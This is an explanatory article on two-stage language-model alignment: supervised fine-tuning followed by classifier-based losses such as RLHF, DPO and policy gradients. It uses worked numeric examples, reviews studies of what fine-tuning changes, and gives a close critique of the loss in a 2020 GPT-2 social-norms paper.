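# Supervised fine-tuning followed by a classifier-based loss in language model alignment

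## The two training stages and the terms they use

Supervised fine-tuning followed by a classifier-based loss is a two-stage method for changing what a language model writes. In the first stage, developers train the model on prompts paired with responses they want it to reproduce. In the second stage, a classifier (a model that assigns labels to texts) rates responses, and the training procedure turns these ratings into a loss, a number that training reduces. Reducing this loss makes poorly rated responses less likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gained wide attention with ChatGPT. Other versions target narrower faults, such as toxic language.

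### Next-token prediction

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Pretraining runs the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. This procedure does not distinguish good text from bad. If a forum post continues with an insult, the lower the probability the model gives the insult, the higher its loss.

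Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give two examples of the result from early GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, a model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." Both outputs are reasonable continuations of a web page, but they are useless as answers. Models can produce abusive text in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin cite Gehman et al. (2020), who found that even entirely non-toxic prompts can lead large models to produce hate speech.

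### The supervised fine-tuning loss

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective and changes the data. The developer collects demonstrations, which are curated responses to prompts, and continues training on those. The datasets often number only in the thousands of examples, so the stage costs a small fraction of what pretraining did. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

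$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. This is the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the target tokens. Implementations usually average it over all the response tokens in a batch.

The loss is summed over the response tokens only. A mask excludes the prompt tokens, which stay in the input as context. In Raschka's example, the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the response has 50, so without the mask about 95% of the loss terms would come from the prompt, and training would mostly teach the model to write users' questions. Sam Marks, in *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data...*, calls omitting the mask by far the most common mistake in empirical alignment research.

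Full masking may not be the best setting. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens. The conventional weights, zero on the prompt and one on the response, did not give the best benchmark average for any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weights beat them by about 6.6% on average. Some of that margin probably arises because the comparison is between one fixed setting and the best of 35, chosen using the same benchmark scores.

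The gradient of the loss shows how training changes the model. The network's last layer outputs a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit as the predicted probability minus a target, which is 1 for the token in the demonstration and 0 for every other token.

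Suppose the vocabulary has three words, the prompt is "Can you help me?", and the demonstration answers "yes". The last column shows the probabilities after one step of size 1, taken directly on the logits. (A real update changes the weights, and so shifts many other predictions too.)

| Word | Probability | Target | Gradient | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.20 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.46 |
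| no | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | 0.31 |
| idiot | 0.30 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.23 |

The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.78. But the logit for "idiot" drops less than the logit for "no", only because the insult started out less likely. The insult's share of the probability left on wrong words rises from 37.5% to about 42%.

If the two starting probabilities are swapped, so that "idiot" has 0.50 and "no" has 0.30, the loss is still 1.61, because the formula contains only the probability of the demonstrated word. A model that tends to insult people therefore gets the same score as one that tends to turn them down politely. Xie and colleagues point out that the demonstrated token is rarely the only valid one. If the vocabulary also included "sure", its target would be 0, the same as for "idiot". SFT lowers the probability of bad responses only by raising the probability of something else, and its loss doesn't rank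 the alternatives, but a classifier can add that ranking.

### Classifiers

A classifier takes in a text, often a prompt together with a response, and outputs a probability $c$ that some label applies, for instance "toxic". Its training data are texts with known labels, $z = 1$ for toxic and $z = 0$ for not toxic, and its usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\left[\, z \log c + (1 - z) \log (1 - c) \,\right]$$

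When the classifier gives a text a 0.9 probability of being toxic, the loss is 0.11 if the text is toxic and 2.30 if it is harmless.

Human judgements often come as comparisons instead of labels. A reward model is a classifier trained on such comparisons. It outputs a score $r$ for each response, and its loss is binary cross-entropy applied to the difference between two scores, $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. Here $r_w$ is the score of the response that people preferred, $r_l$ is the score of the other response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Comparing responses is easier for people than writing demonstrations because, as Jurafsky and Martin observe, people can have an opinion about a result without knowing how to produce it. A developer can also skip the training and prompt a language model with written rules for judging responses, and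 a model used this way is a grader.

All of this trains the judge. It leaves the language model exactly as it was.

### Four routes from a judgement to a gradient

The language model can't be trained by running the classifier on one of its responses and differentiating the classifier's output with respect to the model's weights, because the model picks each word by something like a random draw between 0 and 1. In the example above, a draw below 0.20 gives "yes", a draw from 0.20 to 0.70 gives "no", and anything higher gives "idiot". If the draw is 0.85 and a small change to the weights raises the probability of "yes" to 0.21, the word is still "idiot" and the label is still "toxic", so the derivative of the label is zero. At the few points where a small change does alter the word, the label jumps and has no derivative.

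One way round this is to use the label only to sort texts, and then lower the probability of the tokens in the rejected ones. A simple loss for a rejected token with probability $p$ is $-\log(1-p)$, which shrinks to zero as $p$ does. The loss treats the classifier's label as a constant, so there is no need to differentiate it. For "idiot" at 0.30, this loss pushes the insult's logit down with strength 0.30 and pushes "no" up by 0.21 and "yes" up by 0.09, in proportion to their existing probabilities. It therefore makes the bad word less likely without specifically favouring a good one. In longer texts, it can also penalise harmless words. If the rejected reply is "you are an idiot", the loss applies to "you" and "are" as well, unless something singles out the offending word.

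A second route takes two responses to the same prompt, one judged better than the other, and widens the gap between their scores. The loss has the reward model's form, $-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$, but $s$ is now computed from the probability the language model gives the response. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even when both responses become less likely. For example, if the score is the plain log-probability, and the better response goes from −20 to −25 while the worse one goes from −21 to −30, the loss drops from 0.31 to below 0.01. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for such a fall in the preferred response's probability.

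Reinforcement learning instead samples responses from the model and weights each one's log-probability by a reward. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy. A single label does not change smoothly with the weights, but the average reward over all possible responses does, because each response counts in proportion to its probability. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the gradient of that average with one identity, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. For a reward $R(x,y)$ the result is

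$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

In the policy gradient, the factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make response $y$ more likely. The classifier's score is the reward that multiplies this factor, so the weights move in that direction if the score is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

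If "yes" has a reward of 1, "no" a reward of 0 and "idiot" a reward of −1, the expected update raises the logit for "yes" by 0.22 and for "no" by 0.05, and lowers the logit for "idiot" by 0.27. The SFT loss could not move the logits for the two wrong words, "no" and "idiot", in opposite directions.

A training run estimates the average from a small number of samples, so the estimate is noisy. Lambert describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract a typical reward, called a baseline, from each reward. This makes the estimate steadier without changing the expected gradient. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for this stage, also limits how much a large change to the policy can improve the training objective on one batch of samples.

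The remaining option is to avoid picking a word, which makes it possible to differentiate through the classifier. Neural networks represent each word as a vector of numbers. Instead of the vector for "idiot", the classifier can receive a blend of 0.20 of the vector for "yes", 0.50 of the one for "no" and 0.30 of the one for "idiot". The blend changes smoothly with the language model's weights, so the chain rule can be applied from the classifier's output back into the language model. The same method works with a probe, which is a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. This gives a much more detailed signal than a single reward, because it contains a direction for every number in the classifier's input. However, a classifier trained on real sentences was not trained on blends of words, so its output for them may mean little. Training can also find inputs that lower the classifier's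 score without improving the text.

### The KL penalty

That last danger applies to any imperfect judge. If the only goal is a high score, the policy can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that it will typically forget what it learned in pretraining. The standard guard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The objective to maximise becomes

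$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With the rewards above, the original three probabilities as reference and $\beta = 1$, the best policy answers "yes" 47% of the time, "no" 43% and "idiot" 10%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it answers "yes" almost always. A lower $\beta$ therefore makes the policy follow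 the classifier more closely, including its mistakes. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted towards reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and that many such projects switch them off.

### Fixed data and fresh samples

SFT trains on a fixed dataset. Losses that lower the probability of rejected tokens or compare pairs usually do too, so they need less memory and compute. DPO, for example, needs two models in memory where PPO needs four, and it generates no text during training. But as the policy changes, a fixed dataset no longer matches what it writes. Once the policy has stopped writing the insults in the dataset, further training on them achieves little, and if it has started writing veiled ones, the dataset has no examples of those.

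The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's outputs, so it requires fresh samples, and the classifier must evaluate each new batch. PPO takes several steps on each batch and corrects for how much the policy's probabilities have changed since it generated the batch. Developers can also use fresh text with the losses that need less compute, by sampling and evaluating new responses between rounds of training.

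A classifier can improve a system's output without any training of the language model. A filter blocks responses that the classifier flags, and best-of-N sampling generates several responses and shows the user the one with the highest score. Neither method is a loss, because neither changes the model's weights. Without the classifier, the model would write insults as often as before. Using a classifier to choose demonstrations for SFT does change the weights, but only through the SFT loss, and the model never trains on the examples that the classifier rejects.

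## What supervised fine-tuning on curated pairs changes in a model

Supervised fine-tuning leaves most of a model's top next-token predictions unchanged. In one 2026 comparison, the original and fine-tuned models ranked the same token first at about four in five positions. Even so, fine-tuning on a thousand curated pairs can turn a model that continues web pages into one that answers questions. Researchers disagree about how deeply this changes the model.

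### A controlled comparison of over 1,000 models

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned twelve base models on ten datasets under matched conditions. The models had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from English, Chinese and Japanese projects. The fine-tuning data were all in English and covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language-processing tasks. A standard run used 1,000 examples from one dataset and took about half an hour. The researchers did each standard run twice, once updating every weight and once with LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Further runs mixed the datasets, left one out, or used 20,000 examples. Of the 1,070 runs, 1,059 finished.

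The team then tested the models on twelve benchmarks of mathematics, programming, knowledge, exam questions and open-ended conversation. Alpaca and UltraChat, two sets of machine-written instructions and answers, improved most scores. FLAN, a collection of older tasks rewritten as instructions, lowered most of them, except on a question-answering benchmark that was also one of its sources. Mathematics and code data each helped in their own subject.

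Perplexity, the exponential of a model's average cross-entropy on a text, best predicted improvement. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Harada and colleagues measured each dataset's perplexity under the base model before fine-tuning. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to bring larger gains across many of the models and benchmarks. The length of the examples correlated only modestly with the gains, and similarity in meaning between a dataset and a benchmark had almost no correlation with them (0.11, not statistically significant).

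Within the range of perplexities tested, fine-tuning worked best on text close to what the model could already write. This is a correlation across ten datasets that also differ in subject, source and style, so it does not prove that rewriting a dataset to lower its perplexity would help. The trend also cannot continue to the lowest perplexities, because a demonstration that the model already predicts perfectly has a loss of zero and teaches it nothing.

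In the three models that the team trained on both 1,000 and 20,000 examples, the larger set gave no consistent accuracy advantage. The researchers also mapped 757 fine-tuned models by the probabilities they gave to a fixed set of test questions. The models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by training data. Over successive passes through the data, models trained on different datasets moved towards a common region of the map, which the researchers interpret as a shared direction of instruction-following.

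The study leaves a gap on removing bad text because none of its twelve benchmarks measures toxic or abusive output. The closest is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions.

### Where in the network the changes lie

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal vector. Harada and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the weights most in the layers near the output. However, the correlation between weight change and accuracy gain was highest about 60% of the way up the stack. From that depth onwards, the vectors for the training examples spread over more dimensions than they had before fine-tuning.

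Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern and tested it by training only some of a model's layers. They first compared the published base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, the similarity between the two versions' internal representations stayed above 0.98 until the last few layers, then fell to about 0.94, where 1 means the same geometry. They then applied LoRA to the middle layers alone. In one test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% when LoRA covered every layer. Training only the bottom fifth or only the top fifth of the layers made results worse.

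So the largest edits are not the most useful ones. This may be because the top layers turn the model's intermediate results into words, and a new style of answering requires many changes there without making the answers more correct. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

Activations, the vectors that pass between layers, can also look stable while the features they contain change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Google's small Gemma 3 1B model separately on four tasks, including refusing harmful requests. The activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the originals. Chopra then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into a small number of features, many of which people can interpret. In layer 22 of 26, the similarity of the features fell to 0.71 for the refusal task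 and 0.56 for a logical inference task.

Some of that drop may come from the autoencoder itself. Its developers trained it on the original model, and such autoencoders are known to reconstruct activations less well after the model is fine-tuned. Chopra also started from a version of Gemma that already followed instructions, so the experiment shows the effect of further tuning, not of the first tuning after pretraining.

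### How many token choices shift

Token-level comparisons measure how fine-tuning changes which tokens a model chooses. The fine-tuned model writes a response, always taking its most probable token. At every position, the researcher gives the original model the same prompt and preceding tokens and checks where it ranks the token that the fine-tuned model chose. The position is unshifted if that token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks fourth or lower. In the three-word example from the previous section, "yes" ranked third before the training step and first after it, so its position would be marginal.

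In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied Lin et al.'s (2024) method to models trained on synthetic reasoning problems. They compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and scores each against the group's average.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

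In a 200-token response, 5.5% is about 11 tokens that the original model ranked fourth or lower. The GRPO figure is less than one token. After SFT, the shifted words included "requested", "allowed", "sequence" and "grid", which suggests that the model had picked up the phrasing of its training problems. After GRPO, they included "count", "sum" and "operation". Zhang and colleagues conclude that GRPO changes how the model reasons, while SFT largely changes how it presents the answer. The word lists are weak evidence for this conclusion, because "sum" and "count" are also typical of the training problems.

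The starting models in this study had already gone through post-training, and one was a DeepSeek model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. Fine-tuning a raw pretrained model for the first time could well change it more.

Ranks are also a coarse measure, since a token can stay in first place while its probability goes from 0.4 to 0.99. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared the full distributions instead, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

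$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the original distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$ are identical, and about 0.69 when they have no token in common. The training step that raised the probability of "yes" from 0.20 to 0.46 produced a divergence of about 0.04. Meng and colleagues counted values above 0.1 as high.

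The comparison started from Qwen2.5-32B, a raw pretrained model, and tested on competition mathematics. Two versions trained with reinforcement learning had near-zero divergence from the original model at most positions, more than 83% in one and more than 98% in the other. A version fine-tuned on 42,000 reasoning examples had many more high-divergence positions, spread throughout the response. At those positions, SFT also more often promoted tokens from outside the original model's top three. With the same amount of data and the same number of steps, SFT changed the weights about 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did in the 32-billion-parameter model, and about 7 times as much in a smaller mathematics model.

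The gradients from the previous section explain much of this difference. Suppose a demonstration contains a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.001. SFT raises that token's logit with strength 0.999, because the gradient is the predicted probability minus 1. If reinforcement learning instead gives this token a reward of 1 and every other token a reward of 0, the expected push on its logit is only about 0.001, because the model would choose it once in a thousand samples. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly reorders options that the model already uses, while SFT can raise the probability of a word that the model almost never writes. SFT also has a target at every position, including those where the demonstration's wording is just one writer's habit. A KL penalty would add to the difference but isn't necessary for it, since the training run with the 83% figure had no such penalty.

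A small share of changed tokens can still have a large effect. Meng and colleagues had the original model write answers and replaced about 4% of the tokens, 38 per response, with tokens chosen by one of the models trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 8% to over 25%, roughly the trained model's own accuracy. The experiment did not cover the SFT model, so it doesn't show which of SFT's more numerous changes matter.

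SFT's wider changes are a risk when the demonstrations show bad habits. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming-contest problems without rewriting them as everyday scenarios, its average on general reasoning tests fell from 58.9 to 45.1 after SFT, but only to 56.5 after GRPO. With the rewritten problems, the averages were similar, at 61.6 after SFT and 62.7 after GRPO.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

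In 2023, Zhou et al. introduced LIMA, a set of 1,000 prompt and response pairs. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, and wrote the other 250 themselves. They also proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Solaiman and Dennison had already used a small curated set in PALMS (2021), where they fine-tuned GPT-3 on a "values-targeted" dataset of answers written to express chosen values on sensitive topics.

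The hypothesis is hard to test because "knowledge" and "format" have no agreed definitions. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of alignment that only restyles the output, adds just that part to a base model, and compares the result with the fully aligned model.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the amount of information instead. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. If the program $P$ can use a model's weights $\theta$, this becomes

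$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers built the shortest programs they could from compressed training examples, small weight updates or prompts. The length of each program is an upper limit on that minimum.

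The results from 2025 and 2026 point both ways:

| Study | Evidence for the hypothesis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | 1,000 examples worked about as well as 20,000 | LIMA brought smaller gains than equal samples of Alpaca and UltraChat |
| *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* | Restyling was enough for safety and detoxification | A gap remained on school mathematics and TruthfulQA |
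| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results on some tasks | With a model that had only been pretrained, the best results could take megabytes or gigabytes |

LIMA's weak results count against its selection of examples more than against the hypothesis. Answer length doesn't explain them, since the LIMA and UltraChat samples both averaged between 390 and 400 words.

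Much of the remaining dispute is over what "superficial" should mean. Critics such as Raghavendra et al. (2024) and Lambert argue that if an ability were already in the model, performance would level off after a little training, but on many tasks it keeps rising. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can accept that observation and still call the change small, because 151 kilobytes is tiny compared with the roughly 14 gigabytes that a 7-billion-parameter model takes up at 16 bits per weight. But they count only the length of the finished program, and a developer may need a lot of training to discover which few kilobytes to add. Their results also show that post-training cuts the program length needed by several orders of magnitude, which is a substantial contribution even if it adds no knowledge.

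The evidence for the hypothesis looks strongest on toxicity, where restyling alone was enough. This suggests that the patterns behind the toxic text are still in the weights, so an unusual prompt or a little further training might bring that text back.

### What curated pairs leave undone

SFT directly trains a model only on the contexts in its demonstrations. If no demonstration answers a hostile user, the loss doesn't measure how the model would reply to one, so any improvement there has to come from generalisation. The loss also has no standard of quality apart from the data, so the same loss applied to toxic comments would train a model to write them.

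Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, a position paper, propose giving each target token its own weight $\Phi_t$:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \Phi_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A weight of 1 on every response token gives ordinary SFT. A weight of 0 drops a token from the loss, as the mask does for prompts, and a negative weight makes the token less likely. Negative weights need care because, with $\Phi_t = -1$, the loss falls without limit as the token's probability approaches zero, and the gradient on its logit grows from 0.70 at a probability of 0.30 to 0.99 at 0.01. With the loss $-\log(1-p)$ from the previous section, the gradient shrinks toward zero instead. Whichever loss developers use, they also need a way to decide which tokens should get a negative weight, and curated pairs contain no bad examples to learn that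 from.

Another limit is that the model trains on text it did not write. During SFT it predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. In use, it has to continue from its own output. If each token had a 1% chance of taking the response outside what the demonstrations cover, about 63% of 100-token responses would go off course at some point. Shen and colleagues argue that a model in this position tends to build on its mistake, because every example it trained on began correctly. They give no experiment to support this, and it probably overstates the problem, since pretraining text includes people correcting themselves. But ordinary demonstrations give the model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

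Demonstrations can make a model less truthful. Suppose one of them names the author of an obscure book, and nothing in pretraining taught the model who wrote it. The loss falls only if the model makes that name more likely. Over many such pairs, the model may learn to supply a confident name whether or not it has any basis for one. Zhao and colleagues cite Ren et al. (2024) and Ghosh et al. (2024) for the finding that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage increases fabrication. Writers could guard against this by demonstrating only facts the model already has, but they usually can't tell which facts those are.

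## GPT-2 and a classifier of social norms, 2020

Curated pairs contain no examples of bad text, so a developer who wants a model to avoid it needs another source of judgements about it. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) took these judgements largely from a children's comic. They fine-tuned the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on collections of stories, then trained it again with a loss that included labels from a classifier of social norms. Human judges found that the resulting models wrote about bad behaviour less often. However, on one natural reading, the loss printed in the paper would make them write about it more often.

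### A classifier trained on a comic strip

*Goofus & Gallant* is a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. It puts two characters in the same everyday situation, where Gallant behaves properly and Goofus doesn't, so every sentence comes with a label. For *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, leaving out older strips because manners had changed. They labelled Gallant's actions normative, meaning they conform to what society expects, and Goofus's actions non-normative. They replaced the two names with pronouns, since otherwise a classifier could get a perfect score by looking for the word "Goofus".

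The best classifier was a version of BERT, a Google language model often used to classify text. After training on half the sentences, it labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly, compared with 61.4% for BERT without that training. Twenty people given the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time. The classifier had therefore learned the comic's standards, and perhaps its habits of phrasing, better than ordinary readers could guess them, though that doesn't make it a better judge of behaviour.

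The BERT classifier was less accurate on other kinds of story. Frazier and colleagues tested it on *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, where it scored 74.1%, and on plot summaries from science fiction fan sites, where it scored 65.0%. The *Plotto* accuracy overstates its performance, because a simpler network reached 73.7% there with predictions almost unrelated to the labels. The simpler network's Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.06, while BERT's was 0.34. With some additional training on each collection, BERT's accuracy rose to 83.8% on *Plotto* and 87.4% on science fiction.

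Five American crowd workers labelled each sentence in these two tests. The researchers discarded 345 of the 900 *Plotto* entries and 355 of the 800 science fiction events because the workers disagreed too much about them, so the scores cover the clearer cases. The researchers also told the workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, which is not quite the same as whether it would be wrong.

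The classifier trained on comics also transferred poorly to ROCstories, a collection of very short stories about everyday life, so Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on new labels for those stories.

### Story corpora as the first stage

The first stage used the ordinary SFT loss to train GPT-2 to imitate ROCstories, *Plotto* or the science fiction summaries. Nobody had chosen these stories as examples of good conduct. Frazier and colleagues had removed overtly racist and misogynistic entries from *Plotto* for their own experiments, but the remaining entries included one in which a man forges a friend's name to escape his debts. GPT-2 learned to write stories like these, including the misdeeds in them.

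This departure from the usual recipe makes the results easier to interpret. If a model's behavior improves after the second stage, readers don't have to work out how much of the improvement came from well-chosen demonstrations.

### The printed loss

In the second stage, GPT-2 generates text, the classifier labels it, and the label changes the size of the loss. For a sentence $s$ of $n$ words, let $\bar{L}(s)$ be the mean cross-entropy loss per word:

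$$\bar{L}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_w(X_j, y_j)$$

Here $X_j$ is the vector of logits at position $j$, $y_j$ is the target word, and $L_w$ is the cross-entropy for that word. The full loss adds a punishment $u(s)$:

$$L(s) = \bar{L}(s) + u(s), \qquad u(s) = \rho \, d \, (1 - C(s)) \, \bar{L}(s)$$

The classifier's label $C(s)$ is 1 for an accepted sentence and 0 for a rejected one. The constant $\rho$ sets the strength of the punishment, and the decay factor $d$ weakens it.

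With a strength of 1 and a decay factor of 0.95, consider the loss for a sentence whose mean word loss is 3.0. If the classifier rejects the sentence, the punishment is 1 × 0.95 × 3.0 = 2.85, and the total loss is 5.85. If the classifier accepts it, the punishment is zero and the total loss is 3.0.

A loss affects a model only through its gradient. Here the classifier's label is a constant, so the penalty just multiplies the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy, by 1.95 for a rejected sentence and by 1 for an accepted one. Gradient descent on cross-entropy makes the target words more likely. If the target words are the ones GPT-2 has just generated, training makes a rejected sentence more likely, and takes almost twice as large a step as for an accepted one.

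Peng and colleagues call their method a policy gradient. In a policy gradient the multiplier is a reward, but in their 2020 formula the larger multiplier goes to sentences that the classifier labels as violating social norms. *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping* (Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2018), also from Mark Riedl's group at Georgia Tech, had earlier used a policy gradient with a reward. It trained a model to steer stories towards a chosen event, such as a marriage, by giving higher rewards to verbs that tend to come shortly before it. The best model reached the chosen event in about 94% of stories, up from 38% before this training.

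### What "ground truth" could mean

The paper calls the target word $y_j$ the "ground truth". The term usually means the correct answer in a dataset, which here would be the next word of the original story. It could also mean the word GPT-2 generated, which is the target in a policy gradient.

In the three-word example from earlier, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.20, "no" with 0.50 and "idiot" with 0.30, and the classifier rejects only "idiot". To show the difference, the table gives the average push on each logit from one training step, with the same strength and decay as above.

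| Loss | yes | no | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with a reward of −0.95 for "idiot" and 0 for the others | +0.06 | +0.14 | −0.20 |
| Printed loss, with the model's own word as the target | −0.06 | −0.14 | +0.20 |
| Printed loss, with "yes" from the corpus as the target | +1.03 | −0.64 | −0.39 |
| Printed loss, with "idiot" from the corpus as the target | −0.26 | −0.64 | +0.90 |

When the targets are the model's own words, the printed loss is the exact reverse of the policy gradient. The multipliers are 1 for "yes" and "no" and 1.95 for "idiot". Subtracting 1 from each multiplier doesn't change the average update, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't. This leaves a reward of 0 for accepted words and +0.95 for the insult.

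When the targets are words from the corpus, the loss can make a rejected sentence less likely. GPT-2 writes a continuation, the classifier rejects it, and the model then takes a larger step towards the human-written sentence in the corpus. The effect is the same as in ordinary SFT, except that the steps are larger where the model tends to write sentences that the classifier rejects. The loss also makes "no" less likely, although the classifier had accepted it, and if the human-written sentence is an insult, the loss makes that insult more likely.

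A simpler way to fix the formula is to subtract the punishment instead of adding it. With the model's own words as targets, the multipliers then become 1 for accepted words and 0.05 for rejected ones, and the average update in this example is exactly the policy gradient in the first row. A single wrong sign in the printed equation would therefore explain the whole problem.

*XFBoost* (Peng and Sollami, 2022), a later paper by the same first author, doesn't settle the matter. It uses nearly the same loss, without the decay factor, to train a model that writes descriptions of clothes for online shops. The dataset contains human-written descriptions, which could serve as the ground truth, but Peng and Sollami say that the loss applies to the logits of the generated description, which suggests that the targets are the model's own words.

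The labels in *XFBoost* are inconsistent too. Peng and Sollami use 0 for a description that people preferred and 1 for a bad one when they describe training their reward model, but they use 0 for an undesirable description when they describe the loss. If their program used the first convention throughout, the extra weight would fall on the preferred descriptions, and a loss with the model's own words as targets would work as intended.

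The code for the 2020 experiments could answer the question, but it doesn't appear to be public. The paper's entry in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists no code, and Peng's CV links only to the paper.

The results give some indirect evidence of what the program did. Bad behaviour became less common in all three kinds of story, so the program probably didn't do what the second row of the table shows. A sign error explains the falls more easily than the corpus reading does. The first stage had already trained GPT-2 to imitate the same stories, so more imitation could cause a large fall only if the model had been writing about bad behaviour much more often than the human authors did.

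### Results on generated stories

Peng and colleagues first checked the classifier against people's judgements of generated text and found that the two agreed 81–90% of the time, depending on the dataset. They then had people judge GPT-2's output after each of the two stages.

| Stories | Non-normative after the first stage | Non-normative after the second stage | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
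| ROCstories | 58% | 23% | 60% |
| *Plotto* | 73% | 53% | 27% |
| Science fiction | 27% | 18% | 33% |

The 27–61% reduction given in the abstract of *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* is relative, and more than half of the model's output was still non-normative after training on *Plotto*. The largest improvement was on ROCstories, where the classifier had learned from labels for that kind of story. This is one comparison among three quite different corpora, but it fits with the poor transfer that Frazier and colleagues found.

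The tests were small, with between 50 and 300 samples. With 50 independent samples from each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 percentage points for ROCstories and *Plotto*, and about 8 for science fiction. Even at that size, the 35-point fall on ROCstories is far too large to be chance, but the 20-point fall on *Plotto* would be borderline and the 9-point fall on science fiction could easily be noise. With 300 samples from each model, all three falls would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

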